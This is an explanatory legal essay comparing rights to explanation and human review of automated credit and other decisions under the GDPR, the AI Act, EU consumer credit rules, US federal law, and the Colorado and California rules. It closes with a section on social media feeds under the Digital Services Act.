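The organisation must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used. CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, adds that the person must be able to understand how the organisation used those data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the calculation meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. The organisation must still give an explanation even if its system is complex.

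The Court suggested that it may be enough to tell someone how far a change in their data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The lender in the scorecard example might say, "Two more years at your address would have brought you up to the pass mark." That sentence leaves out income and the missed payment, so the lender would probably have to add that it used them. Experiments have found that people who receive a single counterfactual may follow it even when a faster route exists.

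The words "actually applied" may be the most demanding part of the ruling. If a lender explains its decision with a simplified model that gives the applicant a different result from the real one, it has described a procedure it did not use. The CJEU also held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain any difference between the favourable result it gave CK and the profile that led to her refusal.

It is less clear how CK could verify the company's answer. The Advocate General, who advises the Court before it rules, had proposed that an explanation should let the person objectively check the link between the method and the result. AlgoSoc noted at the time that this is hard to do in a text that must also be short and simple. The Court did not adopt that test. Article 15 gives people access to their own data, so they can check it, but few could tell from a plain summary whether the company had described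 its model truthfully.

Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, observes that the Court gave little detail on how to describe the "procedure and principles". Three of the post's authors represented Dun & Bradstreet in the case, but the observation is fair. Two lenders could write quite different letters and both reasonably claim to have complied.

### How courts weigh trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if that access would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion. A company that considers part of the information secret must give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

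Suppose a lender objects to revealing that it deducts 10 points for each missed payment. The lender would show the authority the whole scorecard. The authority might decide that the applicant needs to know that her missed payment counted heavily and that she would have passed without it, but not the exact weight. It could instead find that the scorecard contains nothing secret, or that she cannot challenge the decision without the weight.

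The authority can also check the lender's explanation against the lender's model, which the applicant cannot do. The authority's staff have a duty of professional secrecy, so the lender does not have to expose its model to competitors. The same procedure applies when checking an explanation would require other people's data, such as the list of scores that the expert wanted. How well this protects applicants depends on the authority's willingness and ability to examine models, and the judgment does not require it to test every explanation it receives.

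The remedy can also be slow. CK won her first court ruling in October 2019, and the CJEU ruled more than five years later. The CJEU only interpreted the law, so an Austrian court still had to apply it to her case.

### Orders and fines

Twelve days after the judgment, the Austrian Data Protection Authority (2025) issued a circular and asked the financial services trade association to forward it to credit agencies. The authority pointed out that a company can be at fault even if it does not know that it is breaking the GDPR, provided it could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful. It also offered to discuss codes of conduct for credit scoring.

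On 28 May 2025 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against another credit agency in a case that began with a complaint in December 2018. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the agency had denied making automated decisions and claimed to have no specific scores for the man who complained. The proceedings revealed that it had sent companies his scores in 2016 and 2018. The court rejected the agency's claim to trade secrecy because the agency had not shown which information was secret and had not handed it over for assessment, despite repeated requests. The court gave the agency four weeks to explain its scoring.

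The man's scores indicated "very good creditworthiness". The Verwaltungsgerichtshof held in December 2025, and again in June 2026, that there must be an actual decision with a significant effect, so a similar complaint might now fail if no company had refused him anything.

The credit agency KSV1870 automatically scored a man, and an energy supplier then automatically refused him a contract. In September 2025 the Austrian Data Protection Authority (2025) ordered both companies to explain themselves. It also prohibited KSV1870 from calculating such scores about him for automated decisions unless he consented, but rejected his request for a similar ban on the supplier's automated decisions. The campaign group noyb (2025), which represented him, reported that the decision was not yet final and expected an appeal. The ban protected only him, so other customers with the same kind of score would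 have had to complain separately.

German regulators have imposed fines over automated credit decisions. In *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (HmbBfDI, 2025), Hamburg's data protection authority reports that a financial company automatically rejected credit card applications from several customers with good credit and did not give them adequate information when they asked for reasons. The authority fined the company €492,000, after substantially reducing the amount because the company cooperated and improved its procedures. The company accepted the fine. Berlin's authority fined Deutsche Kreditbank €300,000 in a similar case in 2023, according to Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines.

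The Hamburg fine made up almost two-thirds of the €775,000 in fines that the authority had imposed in 2025 by the end of September. It was still far below the GDPR's maximum for violating people's rights, which is €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In both German cases the applicants had good credit, so they had an obvious reason to question the refusal. An applicant with a mixed record has the same right to an explanation but is less likely to suspect a fault, so complaints may lead regulators mainly to the most visible mistakes.

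PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* reports that a court in Wiesbaden required SCHUFA to disclose the individual factors behind a score of 85.96%. It also covers a June 2026 ruling by Austria's Verwaltungsgerichtshof on a man's request for the general economic statistics that an agency had used to calculate his score. The court held that these statistics were not his personal data, because the same values may apply to many people, though the score itself remained personal data.

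That ruling concerned the general right to see one's data. The court expressly left open whether the agency must disclose the statistics as part of the "logic involved", so the ruling does not allow the agency to keep its reasoning secret. Suppose an agency deducts points because 8% of people in an applicant's age group default. The applicant cannot demand the 8% figure as data about her, but she may be entitled to learn that her age counted against her.

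### Two disputes about the scope of Article 22

The Austrian consumer association VKI has sued Universal Versand, an online retailer, for automatically refusing to let customers with insufficient credit scores pay by invoice or in instalments. These customers can still pay by card or PayPal. CADE's *Austrian Supreme Court asks EU's top court to clarify rules* sets out the questions that the Austrian court referred to the CJEU, and MLex's *EU judges to weigh if online payment refusals on credit scores* (2025) reports the referral.

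One question is whether losing a payment option affects a customer significantly. It may matter much more to someone who needs a washing machine before payday than to someone with €300 in the bank. Another is whether the automated decision is "necessary" for the contract if the retailer could reasonably have a person check the order. The Austrian court also asked whether the retailer must prove that data such as a customer's address and age are suitable for judging credit risk, and whether it must offer an easy way to challenge the result.

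The European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments published in November 2025, would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. An automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it instead, which would make it easier for retailers and lenders to automate refusals. People would keep the right to human intervention and to contest the decision.

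The proposal becomes law only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on it. In its report on the June 2026 ruling, PPC Land described the package as still contested, with data protection authorities and the Dutch government objecting to parts of it, mainly a narrower definition of personal data. That definition could affect people more than the new wording of Article 22, because they would lose all their GDPR rights over any data that fell outside it. The United Kingdom has already relaxed its own version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows most automated decisions as long as the organisation provides safeguards such as information and human intervention.

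### The AI Act and the new rules on consumer credit

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers many systems used in recruitment, education, public benefits, credit, and life and health insurance. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give them "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system", as quoted by Inside Privacy, along with the main elements of the decision.

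Article 86 covers some decisions that Article 22 does not, because the decision only has to be based on the system's output. A bank could not avoid it by having an employee make the final choice. But the Act does not count software as AI if it only carries out rules that people wrote, so a hand-written scorecard or a scheme like Robodebt would probably fall outside the Act, though the GDPR applies to both. Article 86 also gives no right to human review, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

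The EU has deferred the obligations for the systems in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It is less clear when Article 86, the right to explanation, takes effect. The Commission drafted the deferral to cover Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which define high-risk systems and set out what developers and deployers must do. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it applies from August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A deployer could therefore argue that nobody can use Article 86 before then, and an applicant would be unwise to rely on it alone.

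The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive requires member states to apply new national rules from 20 November 2026. If a lender uses automated processing to assess a loan applicant's creditworthiness, the applicant can ask for human intervention. This includes a clear explanation of the assessment and its logic, a chance to express a point of view, and a review of the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses a loan must tell the applicant without delay, disclose any automated processing, and inform them of the right to a human assessment.

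The directive's rules apply even if the decision was not solely automated, so an applicant does not have to prove that the employee who signed her refusal played no other part in it. The rules cover most consumer loans of up to €100,000, but an applicant can use them only once her country has put them into national law.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR. Its oldest explanation rights apply to credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give their main reasons for refusing credit. If a lender's notice mentions only the right to ask for reasons, the applicant has 60 days to ask and the lender then has 30 days to reply. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires lenders to send the applicant's credit score and the key factors behind it.

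These laws apply whether a person, a scorecard or a neural network made the decision, so it doesn't matter whether the decision was "solely" automated. A lender may not simply write that the applicant failed to reach the required score, but the reason it gives can still be as short as "length of residence".

The CFPB once gave lenders stricter guidance. In a 2022 circular, it stated that a lender cannot use a complex algorithm if this prevents the lender from giving specific and accurate reasons. In a 2023 circular, it warned lenders not to pick the nearest phrase from its sample form if that phrase did not reflect the real reason. For example, a lender that reduced someone's credit limit because of where they shopped should not just write "purchasing history".

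The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The Act and Regulation B remain in force, so a lender that does not know why its model rejected an applicant still cannot lawfully invent a reason. Courts can reach that conclusion from the regulation itself, which requires the reasons to be specific. But lenders have lost a clear statement of how the regulator would apply the rules, which applicants could also quote in complaints.

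Applicants can sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act without waiting for a regulator, and can claim their actual losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages. Neither federal law gives them a right to have a person reconsider the refusal.

### Colorado and California from January 2027

Colorado has passed a wider law, Senate Bill 26-189, to replace its 2024 AI act. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), it covers decisions on education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. It applies to systems that "materially influence" such a decision. These systems can include ones that only give a human decision-maker a score or recommendation.

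Most of the duties begin on 1 January 2027. A deployer must clearly notify people when they interact with such a system. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to describe the system's role in plain language. The person can ask for the data the system used, have factual errors corrected, and request "meaningful human review and reconsideration".

A description of the system's role can leave out the reasons for the decision. A lender might write, "Our software estimated your risk of default, and we refused applications above a set level." That is accurate but doesn't mention the applicant's missed payment. The attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, must adopt rules by 1 January 2027 to clarify what these descriptions have to contain, and those rules will largely determine whether the applicant learns anything she can use.

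Colorado also addresses the problem that arose with SCHUFA, where the organisation using a score could not explain it. Developers must give deployers instructions for human review and documentation on a system's intended uses, training data and known limitations. Both must keep compliance records for at least three years.

Enforcement is weaker, because only the attorney general can enforce the act and, until 2030, must first give a company 60 days' notice to correct a violation if correction seems possible. For example, if a lender missed a deadline of 14 February 2027 for sending a description and the attorney general gave notice on 1 March, the lender could send the description on 30 April, two and a half months late, and probably avoid legal action. The act gives individuals no new right to sue. They can still sue for discrimination under existing law, and the act sets out how to divide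 fault between the developer and the deployer in such cases. Some organisations are exempt to the extent that they comply with other legal duties, so the act may add less for customers of regulated lenders.

California's privacy agency has issued rules on automated decisions, and businesses that already use such systems must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules cover decisions on lending, housing, education, employment and health care. A business must notify people before it uses the system and let them opt out, with exceptions. In many cases it does not have to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. If a person asks, the business must explain the system's logic and how it used the output in their case.

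The rules apply only if the system replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A person counts as involved if they know how to interpret the output, consider it alongside other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. This definition excludes someone who merely approves whatever the screen shows. A business is not covered by the rules if a reviewer who meets this definition takes part in every decision, but in Colorado it would still have to provide a notice and a description if the system materially influenced the result.

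### One refused loan under each set of rules

| Rules | Trigger | Content | Deadline | Human review | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | A solely automated decision with a significant effect, including a score on which others draw strongly | An intelligible account of the data and procedure used | Normally one month after a request | Yes, if the decision relies on a contract or consent | Regulators; individual lawsuits |
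| EU consumer credit rules | Automated processing in a credit assessment | The assessment, its logic and its risks | Notice of refusal without delay | On request | National regulators and courts |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on a listed high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | None stated | No | National authorities |
| US credit law | A refusal of credit | The main reasons, plus the score and key factors if the lender used a credit report | 30 days | No | Regulators; individual lawsuits |
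| Colorado | A system that materially influences an adverse decision | The system's role; the data, with correction of errors | 30 days | On request | Attorney general |
| California | A system that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement | Advance notice; logic and use of the output on request | 45 days, which the business can extend | An appeal in some cases | Privacy agency and attorney general |

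The applicant who scored 11 on a scorecard with a pass mark of 15 has an income of 30,000, one missed payment and three years at her address. If she lives in Vienna and the software refused her without human review, she can ask the lender under the GDPR to explain the decision and have a person reconsider it. A good explanation might read: "We used your income, your payment record and your time at your address. The missed payment counted most against you. Without it, or with two more years at your address, we would have approved the loan."

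If an employee had to approve each refusal, the lender might argue that the decision was not solely automated. Once Austria applies the new consumer credit rules, that argument would no longer help the lender, because it used automated processing in assessing the applicant. Article 86 would add little even after December 2027, because the lender uses a hand-written scorecard.

If the applicant lived in Denver, the lender would send her the letter that federal law requires within 30 days of her completing the application. If the lender compared her with applicants who had barely passed, the letter would list missed payments first and income second. It would not include the fact that she was four points short or that two years at her address would have been enough. From January, she might also receive the description of the software's role that Colorado requires and could request human review,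 unless the lender is exempt. If she lived in Los Angeles, she might receive only the federal letter, because California's privacy law exempts much of the data that banks handle under federal financial privacy rules.

If the missed payment never happened, she can have the record corrected in all three places. If she missed it only because she was in hospital, she has no federal right in the United States to make a lender consider that. In Vienna, and in Colorado if the act covers her lender, she can at least present the hospital letter to a human reviewer. The reviewer may still refuse her, and reviewers do not reliably make better decisions than the systems they check.

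Finally, suppose her file is complete and the lender has correctly predicted a 12% risk of default, which is above its cut-off of 10%. These rules require the lender to explain the refusal and, in some places, to review it, but none of them requires it to raise the cut-off or consider how much she needs the car.

### Whether any of these rights reaches a feed

Most of these rules do not cover social media feeds. Colorado's and California's apply only to particular kinds of decisions, which do not include ranking posts. The AI Act's list of high-risk systems does not include social media recommenders. Article 22 of the GDPR could in theory apply to a feed, but a user would have to show that an automated selection had a significant effect, which is hard when the harm builds up over thousands of posts.

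Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to set out in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommender systems, including those that rank feeds. Platforms must identify the most significant criteria, explain why some matter more than others, and describe any options users have for changing the parameters. If a platform offers several ways of ranking, users must be able to switch between them easily. Under Article 38, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling.

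If a platform gives a reply ten times the weight of a like, a jibe about a user's home town can outrank a friend's photos. Under Article 27 the platform should disclose that it predicts replies and explain why they matter so much. It may not have to publish the figure of 10, and it does not have to tell the user why the jibe appeared above the photos. Wachter and her colleagues thought the GDPR required roughly this kind of general description for automated decisions.

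Unlike the loan applicant, the user can switch to a different system. In October 2025 a Dutch court ordered Meta to make it easier for users in the Netherlands to choose a feed without profiling on Facebook and Instagram, and to stop resetting that choice when they closed the app or moved to another section. A feed without profiling may still show posts from accounts that the user followed because of earlier recommendations. The Act does not require platforms to offer a feed that ranks posts by what users say they value.

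People who post on a platform have stronger rights than people who only read it. If a platform demotes a post because it considers the post illegal or against its rules, it must give the author a specific statement of reasons. The author can complain, and the platform may not decide the complaint by automated means alone. These rights don't apply when a post gets few readers only because the system predicted few replies.

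Adverts are the only items that every user can ask about individually. Article 26 requires platforms to let users see, from the advert itself, the main parameters that determined who would receive it. A man who sees an advert for a driving job could learn that the employer was targeting men, but a woman looking for the same work would not see the advert and so could not use it to find out why she was excluded.
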